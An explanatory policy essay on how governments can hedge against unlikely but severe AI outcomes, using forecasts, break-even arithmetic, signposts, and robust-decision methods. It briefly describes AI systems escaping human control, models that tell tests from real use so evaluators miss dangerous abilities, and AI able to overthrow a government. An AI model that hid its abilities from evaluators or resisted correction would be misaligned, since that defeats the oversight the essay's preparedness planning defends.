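# Cheap hedges against unlikely but severe AI outcomes, and when governments should act on them

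## The problem of acting before the danger is certain

Governments stockpile vaccines, build flood barriers and test the reserves of healthy banks because a pandemic, a flood or a bank run would do enormous harm, even if it is unlikely in any given year. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have led researchers, officials and some AI companies to propose similar preparations against sudden mass unemployment, the capture of power by a few people, and very large accidents or attacks. Many of these proposals recommend buying cheap protection now and deciding in advance what evidence would justify expensive measures later.

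Fire safety in an ordinary house illustrates every part of that plan. A fire that destroys the house is a *tail outcome*, one that people judge unlikely but very harmful. The owner pays a small premium for fire insurance and installs a smoke alarm. Both are *hedges*, cheap measures taken now that reduce the harm of a tail outcome or make a later response work better. Evacuating the family at night while firefighters flood the ground floor is a *costly action*, worth taking only if the tail outcome has become likely enough. Smoke in the hallway is a *signpost*, an observable fact that people track because it changes how likely the tail outcome is. The family's rule that everyone leaves and someone calls the fire brigade when the alarm sounds is a *trigger*, a commitment made in advance to respond in a stated way when a signpost reaches a stated level.

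For a smoke alarm, the *threshold* is the density of smoke that sets it off. An alarm set off by burnt toast is a *false alarm*. The *lead time* is the time between the alarm and the first water on the flames. A family that lives forty minutes from the fire station has reason to want a more sensitive alarm than a family next door to it.

Home insurers set premiums from the records of millions of houses, so they know fairly well how often houses burn. No such record exists for AI policymakers to use. Unlike a burned house, a lost democracy can't be restored with a payout, so a hedge against a severe AI outcome mostly has to work before or during the harm.

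### Three kinds of tail outcome

Rapid displacement of workers means that AI takes over paid work faster than people can find other work. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid case, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, experts expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. Karger and colleagues call such shifts substantial but not historically unprecedented. The unlikely but severe outcome is a loss of that size or larger within a few years. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI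 company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

Concentration of power means that a small group, in a government or a company, uses AI to gain control that voters, courts and rivals can no longer check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert forecasts for the government case, from a survey in May and June 2026. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on a standard democracy index. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040, but under rapid AI progress saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight would join them. The index rates countries, so it might not capture a company that slipped out of its government's control.

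Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop or correct them. Large-scale misuse means that people use AI to cause mass harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The likelihood of such events depends heavily on their size. In the same survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert's estimate for 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These experts therefore consider only the most extreme events unlikely, and a government that prepares for a serious AI accident is preparing for something they think will probably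 happen.

### Too early or too late

A rule that comes too early may address the wrong risks, since its drafters have to guess which systems will be dangerous and how. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, lists other drawbacks: compliance expenses that large firms bear more easily than start-ups, barriers to the open release of models, and limits on defensive uses of AI. Premature rules may also deter research, and this harm is easy to underrate because nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued.

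A policy that comes too late may have no effect. Once a developer has published the files that make up a trained model, no regulator can recall every copy. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining schemes need years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that starts on them after the layoffs leaves workers unprotected through the worst of the job losses.

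The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that recommends no policy, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Testing before release has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

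Some companies have already acted without proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards presumably cost the companies much less than holding the models back would have.

Many people conclude that governments should err on the side of acting early, since a catastrophe would do more harm than wasted preparation. Sarma and colleagues take that argument seriously but warn that, without limits, it can be used to defend almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough. The argument works best for evaluation staff, monitoring and technical expertise, which remain useful even if the disaster never comes. Before imposing a ban or a licensing regime, a government needs some idea of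 how likely the disaster is.

### How far the forecasts differ

Much of the forecasting concerns the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Each of the three tail outcomes becomes more likely, or comes sooner, if AI gets that far. Sarma and colleagues collected estimates made by several methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds a survey from April and May 2026. Its strict definition of AGI is a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

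| Forecasters | Event | Central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own, easier test | About 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Models based on growth in computing power, with updated trends | AGI | Around 2030 | Sarma and colleagues |
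| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI by the strict definition | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI by the strict definition | 2047, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Differences in wording explain part of the spread. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two similar-sounding events. The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The middle half of the panel's distribution runs from 2039 to 2065. Together, these figures imply a chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though the estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. Laws that parliaments pass today can easily still be in force in 2039, so a one-in-five chance of AGI by then matters to ministers now, even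 if 2050 sounds distant.

Other well-informed people expect much more, much sooner. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at around 20%. In another episode, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the safety research group Alignment Research Center, said that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

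Recent experience favours the forecasts of faster progress, at least on what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress, while leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class, the most famous in the field, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But most forecasters were right to expect little effect on national output and employment by now. People who predict test scores well may not be as good at predicting effects on jobs or governments.

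More evidence will not necessarily bring agreement in time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. They trace the dispute to three questions: whether present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, how quickly the economy would absorb such systems, and how quickly AI would improve once it did most AI research itself.

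The evidence that would settle these questions tends to arrive late or stay private. Sarma and colleagues would look to training runs that cost $10 billion or more for evidence on computing power. Evidence on economic uptake may not arrive until systems are far more capable than today's. The best data on how much AI speeds up AI research is in the companies' internal records. Even a firm date for AGI would not end the argument over jobs, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about when it will arrive.

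The experts' opinions are changing, but slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ten-level scale, where electricity is at 8 and agriculture at 9. If the shortest forecasts are right, governments will have to make their main decisions while experts still disagree this much.

Agreement about the odds may matter less than it seems. Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by a factor of two or more, yet in Patel's account both think that a plan is needed and that nobody has an adequate one. Two officials who accept the same forecast can also choose opposite policies because they weigh security and innovation differently.

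### Four stances

One approach is to leave AI risk largely to the market. Bullock (2026), a legal researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes its libertarian form as "permissionless innovation", in which government enforces existing law, encourages voluntary standards, and otherwise does not intervene. Supporters can point to the harm done by premature rules and the benefits people lose when a useful product is delayed. The approach protects least against harms too large for any company to pay for, because liability beyond what would bankrupt a firm does not deter it any further.

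The precautionary stance requires developers to show that the most advanced systems are safe before building or releasing them. A pause on training is a similar policy. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for one in November 2026. If a mistake could be irreversible, delay is a small loss by comparison. On the same panel, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". He argued that enforcing the ban would itself concentrate power.

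Governments can also regulate by prediction, choosing the forecast they find most credible and fitting policy to it. They might impose strict safety requirements soon if they think AGI is close, or take a relaxed approach to retraining if they think it is far off. Rules and budgets with long lead times can then be ready when people need them. Some forecasts have been good enough to use. Todd reckons that when company leaders promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to eighteen would have done pretty well. But the forecasts in the table above differ, and a law timed for 2030 would differ from one timed for 2050. Sarma and colleagues also rate specific dates among the least reliable signals that forecasters offer.

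The remaining stance is to prepare now and decide later. Bullock and his co-author Christoph Winter call their version "radical optionality", which means avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate well if the need comes. Some of the preparation consists of *no-regret measures*, which are worth taking whether or not the severe outcome occurs. Libertarian critics expect a government with new powers to find uses for them, while supporters of strict regulation think preparation alone is not enough to meet the danger. There may also be too little time, since much of the preparation would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right. Governments could also put off the decision indefinitely. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone of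 this kind changed policy dramatically. They therefore want triggers that prompt a reassessment, and they doubt that triggers should set off an automatic response.

Preparing now and deciding later requires more detail than rival strategies, because a government that adopts it has to say what it will buy and what would make it act. It has to work out what a hedge is worth when the event will probably not happen, and how to choose among hedges when its advisers disagree about the odds. The hedges are of three kinds: those that let a government see and respond, those that soften a sudden loss of work and wages, and those that keep power from concentrating in a few hands. The government must then decide which signs to watch, how informative each one is, and where to set the threshold for costly action. Other fields have long used pre-set triggers, and their record offers evidence on who decides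 that a trigger has fired and whether anyone then acts. These questions have to be examined before judging how much of the strategy the evidence supports.

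## How to work out what a hedge is worth

Most hedges against a tail outcome will look like wasted money afterwards, since the outcome probably won't come. Whether one is a good buy depends on four numbers: the probability of the tail outcome, the loss it would cause, the share of that loss the measure would avert, and the cost of the measure. Multiplying the first three gives the loss the measure averts on average. A government should act when

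probability × loss × share of loss averted > cost.

Dividing both sides by the loss and the share averted gives the *break-even probability*, the probability of the tail outcome above which an action is worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of loss averted).

Suppose an AI disaster would do $1,000 billion of damage and a government's advisers consider it 2% likely. An emergency programme costing $50 billion would avert half the damage if the government already had trained staff, legal powers and rehearsed plans, but only a tenth if it had to improvise. For a prepared government, the programme would save $500 billion if the disaster came, so it breaks even when the disaster is 10% likely (50 ÷ 500). For an unprepared government, it would save $100 billion and break even at 50%. Neither government should launch the programme at the advisers' estimate of 2%.

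The advisers don't need an exact probability, because a prepared government only has to decide whether the true figure is above or below 10%. Some theorists think even this is too much to ask, and prefer decision rules that use no probabilities. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) answers them with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people who refuse to put a number on a risk still behave as if they had one. By this argument, a prepared government that declines the programme is behaving as if the disaster were less than 10% likely.

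The formula counts a dollar lost in a disaster the same as a dollar spent in a normal year. But homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fire, because losing the house would ruin them. Similarly, if a disaster would leave a country much poorer, the true break-even probability is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

### What it is worth to decide later

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait and see. *Option value* is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), analysed it for a natural area that someone wants to develop. People who wait can still build next year, but if they build now and later learn that the area was precious, they can't get it back. The average benefits of development therefore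 have to exceed the average costs by some margin, even if the decision-maker doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry showed in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible course too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). One of their examples is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one item a year for ever. The item sells for $200 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now yields an average profit of $600, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an average of $773 in today's money, because the owner avoids the loss from building when the price falls.

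Waiting makes sense when the money can't be recovered, useful information is on its way, and the delay does little harm. By waiting, the factory owner loses one year's sales, but a government that waits for more evidence about AI could lose far more, because some harms are permanent. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to wait or a reason to act early. The government can't recover the $50 billion once it spends it, but a published model or a captured state may also be impossible to take back.

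Cheap preparation eases this conflict because it commits little money and makes late action more effective. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and keeping as many long-term options open as possible, whatever course the technology takes.

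### The example with a signpost

Suppose the government in the example can watch a signpost that fires in 80% of cases where the disaster is coming and in 10% of cases where it isn't. Imagine 1,000 governments in the same position. Twenty of them will face the disaster, and the signpost fires for 16 of those. It also fires for 98 of the 980 that won't. So it fires for 114 governments in total, of which 16, or 14%, will face the disaster. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence.

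Most of the alarms are still false, but the probability has risen from 2% to 14%. That is above the 10% a prepared government needs to justify acting, but far below the 50% an unprepared one needs. The table gives the average result of each policy before subtracting the cost of preparing.

| Policy | Average loss averted | Average spending on the programme | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
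| Act at once, unprepared | $2bn | $50bn | −$48bn |
| Act at once, prepared | $10bn | $50bn | −$40bn |
| Act if the signpost fires, unprepared | $1.6bn | $5.7bn | −$4.1bn |
| Act if the signpost fires, prepared | $8bn | $5.7bn | +$2.3bn |

An unprepared government does best to ignore the signpost, so it gains nothing. A prepared government gains $2.3 billion on average by acting on it. If the preparation costs $1 billion, the net gain is $1.3 billion. In this example, neither the preparation nor the signpost is worth anything without the other, because a prepared government with no signpost would stay at 2% and never act, and an unprepared government with a signpost would never reach 50%.

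The preparation is only narrowly worth its $1 billion price. The initial probability of the disaster has to be above roughly 1.6%. If it were 1%, seeing the signpost would raise it only to about 7.5%, the government would rightly do nothing, and it would have wasted the $1 billion. The preparation would also not be worth its price if the signpost appeared too late to help in more than about one in six of the real cases it detects.

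The conflict between the two kinds of irreversibility is easier to see at higher initial probabilities. Between 10% and 33%, a prepared government does better to act at once than never to act, but better still to wait for the signpost. Above 33%, the disaster would remain more than 10% likely even if the signpost did not appear, so there is no reason to wait for it. This assumes that late action works as well as early action. If the delay cut the share of the loss that the programme averts from a half to a quarter, immediate action would become the better choice at about 13% instead of 33%.

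### What published calculations find

Nobody knows these numbers for AI, but several economists and philosophers have tried plausible values. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the rules that US agencies use to judge safety regulations. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new germs, and AI safety research. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion.

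To estimate the benefit, Shulman and Thornley start with the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the risk from the three sources at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. They assume that the package would cut the risk this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the cut would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.

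US agencies value small reductions in the risk of death by studying what people pay for safety and what extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. The resulting figure is called the value of a statistical life. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost. Roughly 80% of it would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

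Most of these choices make the spending look less worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a central value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk, which no data can confirm. Shulman and Thornley defend 0.1 percentage points as a low bar because the package would only have to prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand ways the decade might go. On their cautious figures, it would break even at about one in 1,600. But most of the money is for pandemic defences, which they think the government could justify by the cost of Covid-19 alone. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, so a reader can accept the case for the whole package and still doubt that the AI part is worth funding.

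RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment* (2026) applies break-even analysis to a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy, using a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. An October 2025 report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applies the same approach to prevention, mitigation and response more broadly. RAND says they consider "what must be true" for the benefits of such measures to justify the costs.

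Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for a research programme on AI. How far a programme of that size must lower the probability of disaster to justify its cost depends overwhelmingly on how much damage the disaster would do. The programme would have to lower the probability of the invented disaster, which does $1,000 billion of damage, by a full percentage point, from 2% to 1%. If the disaster would kill 5 billion people, a reduction of about one in 65,000 would be enough, using Shulman and Thornley's cautious method of valuing the loss. People who disagree about an AI safety budget may therefore agree about what research can achieve and differ only on how bad the worst case is.

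The Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums. He starts from Covid-19, which led people to give up much of their ordinary economic life although he puts its mortality rate at only around 0.3%. According to Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, his model implies that the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk, and over 20% in some scenarios. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than average annual output per person. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures would cost about $1 billion a year. They priced measures that had already been proposed, while Jones calculated how much would be worth spending if the money reduced risk as his model assumes. His result is a good reason to look for more measures to fund, but it doesn't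 prove that $310 billion worth of useful ones exists.

All these calculations need a probability and a loss, and for AI both are hard to estimate. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often a drug causes it, whereas AI analysts may not have thought of the harm at all. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and an independent team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and that the teams repeat this process so that fewer disasters remain unimagined. They expect this to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because underwriters who have to price an implausible scenario will give it a low probability.

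Insurers already do part of this work for terrorism by estimating losses. In 2024 the US government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the south-west. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) calls for the federal government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise assumed the attack would happen and did not have to estimate its probability. Losses are probably easier to estimate than probabilities for AI too. Once officials have a credible loss estimate, they can use the break-even formula to work out how likely they would have to think the outcome is for the hedge to be worth its cost.

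### Would a 5% chance of helping justify almost any sum?

The table shows the most a government should pay for a 5% chance of averting a disaster completely. Readers can use it to check whether such a small chance justifies almost any spending when the stakes are this high.

| How likely the disaster is without the measure | $1,000 billion of damage | 5 billion deaths, valued by Shulman and Thornley's cautious method |
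|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 billion | $646 billion |
| Certain | $50 billion | $32 trillion |

The claim is nearly true only in the bottom right corner, where the sum is about a year of US output and the catastrophe is certain unless the measure works. Even there the method is questionable, because it implies a payment of about $98,000 from every American, and the prices people put on very small risks are a poor guide to what they could pay to avoid a large one. At 2%, the case for heavy spending is still strong if billions of lives are at stake, but $646 billion over ten years is about 0.2% of US output, far less than "almost any spending". For a disaster that does $1,000 billion of damage, the right limit is $1 billion.

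These are also limits on spending for a whole programme, but budget decisions depend more on what the next dollar would add. If the first $10 billion of research provides most of the 5% chance, another $100 billion may add almost nothing, even though the total stays under the limit.

The money has other uses as well. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the most effective health charities save a life for roughly $5,000. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves on average, but the charities save lives in poor countries, so a fair comparison has to count foreign lives on both sides. If the $400 billion package cuts the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. The charities are still about sixteen times cheaper, or about three times if the cut is 0.5 points. They couldn't absorb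 $400 billion at that price, though, and governments rarely choose between the two. The more realistic alternatives are road safety, hospitals and pollution control, and Shulman and Thornley argue that their package saves American lives more cheaply than much of that spending.

### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

So far the invented disaster has had a single size, but a real one could be ten or a hundred times worse. The value of a hedge therefore depends on how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. If a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, the $1,000 billion disaster contributes $20 billion to the average loss, the next size up contributes $2 billion, and anything larger hardly matters. If a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely, each tenfold increase in size adds another $20 billion, and the total keeps growing as long as larger losses are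 possible. Statisticians call this second kind of distribution fat-tailed.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that people have too little data on extreme climate outcomes to rule out very bad ones, so their estimates should have fat tails. If losses also hurt more and more as people approach destitution, the average harm has no upper limit, and society should in theory give up nearly everything to avoid it. Weitzman didn't recommend that, but he concluded that cost-benefit results for such problems depend heavily on assumptions about the extremes, which analysts often make without much thought. William Nordhaus replied that the theorem depends on special assumptions about how fat the tail is and how people value consumption close to zero.

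An analysis of AI risks should include the larger losses to see how much they change the result, but even a fat tail doesn't automatically justify costly action. In the example, adding a 0.2% chance of losing $10,000 billion and a 0.02% chance of losing $100,000 billion triples the average loss to $60 billion. If the $50 billion programme has been prepared and would halve all three losses, it would avert $30 billion on average. That is much closer to break-even but still less than the programme costs, so it is not worth launching today.

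A related objection is that arithmetic of this kind can justify anything. Someone who wants $50 billion for a measure with a one-in-a-million chance of working only has to describe a disaster that costs $50,000 trillion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon, so he promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over the wallet. Shulman and Thornley raise a version of it against some longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. They argue that if the loss of all future generations counts as overwhelmingly bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it relies on what living people are willing to pay, which is limited by how much money they have.

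Officials could instead ignore every probability below some cut-off. Phillips-Robins reports that some US agencies do this, and advises against it because the cut-off is arbitrary. Officials could also end up ignoring a thousand separate dangers because each is too unlikely to count, even though the chance of at least one happening can be quite high. He recommends that agencies do the calculation but also justify the policy in words whenever the result rests on a very small probability of an enormous loss. They would have to explain how the disaster would happen and why the measure would stop it, which the mugger can't do. Very small probabilities are also hard to distinguish from zero, or from a similar chance that the measure makes things worse.

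The case for most AI hedges doesn't depend on tiny probabilities of disaster. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave even the most extreme AI catastrophe a 1% to 5% chance by 2050, and people buy insurance against less likely events. The objection about tiny probabilities has more force against particular measures. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and a research grant has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing it, the chance that the grant averts a disaster is one in five million. Nobody can estimate such a number well enough to base a budget on it.

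### Costs and benefits outside the budget

The $50 billion in the example covers only what the treasury pays. A programme that halts the release of new models, for instance, also delays medicines and other products. If those losses come to $12 billion, the $1 billion of preparation is no longer worth buying, because the action it prepares for has become too expensive. If they come to a little over $20 billion, even a prepared government should ignore the signpost.

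Some of the burden falls on customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among its customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research. Extra computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two. With the model's standard settings, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. Customers then get worse service, a loss that doesn't appear in any government budget. Taking the computing power from capability research instead gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays new capabilities and the services that depend on them. Gan's percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so they are more useful for deciding who should bear the burden than for estimating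 how much safety the money would buy.

A loss of liberty is harder to quantify. If enforcing a ban on training requires the surveillance state that Max Hodak warned of, the ban makes one tail outcome less likely but another, the concentration of power, more likely. The same calculation should include that increase in probability, multiplied by the loss that outcome would cause. Some people would reject a surveillance state even if the calculation favoured it, and they can treat liberty as a limit on which measures a government may consider.

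A government can usually pass only a few unpopular laws in a term, too. If it shuts down an industry over a false alarm, it will find it harder to act on the next warning. In the example, 98 of every 114 alarms are false, so this problem would come up often.

Hedges can also have benefits that the simple formula leaves out. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents well short of catastrophe to happen regularly, as they do with other complex technologies. Countries and companies that contain them well would keep more of the gains from AI, and might overtake rivals that developed the technology first. Suppose the $1 billion of preparation also saves $200 million a year in ordinary incidents. It would then pay for itself in about five years even if the disaster never happens, whatever probability the advisers gave it.

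## Choosing hedges when nobody agrees on the odds

Governments usually decide what to prepare for by scoring each risk for likelihood and impact and starting with the highest scores. UK officials do this in a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report of December 2021, officials chose which risks to include by how likely each was to happen within two years. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a horizon of five years for accidents and natural hazards, but still two years for malicious threats such as cyberattacks. Officials also leave out risks they judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

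That floor would not exclude the severe AI outcomes that forecasters describe. The median expert gives a 1% to 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 500 a year if the risk is the same every year. The short horizon matters more, because over five years the chance is roughly 0.2% to 1%. That falls in the second-lowest of the register's five likelihood bands, or in the lowest if most of the danger comes later. The impact score can't make up for this because it stops at 5, and a national power cut already scores 5. An AI catastrophe with hundreds of millions of deaths would therefore rank below an ordinary pandemic.

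Officials class AI itself as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assess it by a separate method. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied by pointing to AI's classification as a chronic risk.

Even a correct ranking can lead to the wrong preparations. UK officials had ranked a pandemic among the country's gravest risks for over a decade before COVID-19, but they planned for influenza. In a House of Lords debate (2023), Lord Arbuthnot recalled officials' advice that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, COVID-19 had killed some 211,000. Mengesha and colleagues add that the planners had not allowed for people without symptoms spreading the disease. The UK now plans for an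 unknown pathogen, "disease X", and for consequences common to many emergencies.

### Testing a measure against many futures

In the early 1990s, RAND researchers began developing robust decision making, a method for problems like this. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today will serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring. Lempert and Popper call a strategy robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever future arrives, even if it is not the best strategy in any future.

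Analysts start with a proposed policy and a computer model of how it would perform. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions they are unsure about, and then look for the conditions that the bad results share. Policymakers amend the policy or add a hedge to cover those conditions, and the analysts test it again. Policymakers consider probabilities at the end, when they judge whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

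In the invented $1,000 billion disaster, for example, preparation is worth its cost at any probability above about 1.6%. An adviser who puts the probability at 2% and one who puts it at 10% can therefore agree to buy the preparation, and discuss instead whether the signpost would come early enough.

A robust strategy often has adjustments built in. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which keeps emissions cuts going but stops them from becoming too expensive. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) develops the idea into a planning method. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal. For example, a dike built for half a metre of sea-level rise is no longer enough once the sea rises further, whether that happens in 2060 or 2110. They then map which measures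 can follow which, and favour first steps that leave several later options open. They watch the sea level and start the next measure early enough to finish it before the old one fails.

People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on this map, and the same should be true of some AI hedges. An unemployment fund that can support two million claimants will fall short if three million apply, whether that happens in 2029 or 2045. But an AI system's abilities can change within months, while sea level changes over decades. Several hedges might fail at almost the same time, before the government could build replacements, so an AI pathway needs many more of its later measures ready in advance.

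### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret lets a government choose a policy without any probabilities. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best available policy for the future that occurs. The government finds the largest regret each policy could cause and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies this to the invented disaster, in billions of dollars. Preparing for the emergency programme costs $1 billion, and the programme itself costs $50 billion and halves the damage.

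| Policy | No disaster, no alarm | Disaster with warning | Disaster without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 449 | 449 | 449 |
| Prepare, and launch if the signpost fires | 1 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Prepare and launch now | 51 | 0 | 0 | 51 |

If the disaster comes with a warning, a government that does nothing loses $1,000 billion. A government that has prepared loses $551 billion, which is half the damage plus $51 billion of spending. The regret of doing nothing is the difference, $449 billion.

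The rule selects an immediate launch, even though that loses about $40 billion on average at the advisers' estimate of 2%. It gives a disaster without warning, which has only a 0.4% chance in the example, the same weight as the future in which nothing happens. If the planners had left that disaster out, the largest regret from preparing and waiting would have been $1 billion, and the rule would have selected that policy. Whoever writes the list of futures can therefore decide the result. Regret is more useful when analysts calculate it across many futures, look for a policy that rarely does badly, and then examine the exceptions one by one.

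### A trial run for AI crises

Analysts who plan for rivers and reservoirs can run models thousands of times. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI crisis, so Mengesha and colleagues used people's judgements in their pilot study of August 2026. The study borrows capability-based planning from defence and homeland security, in which planners ask what a government would have to be able to do in a wide range of crises, and leave aside which crisis is most likely. A *response capability* is something a government can do in a crisis, as distinct from what an AI model can do. Mengesha and colleagues define each one as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use.

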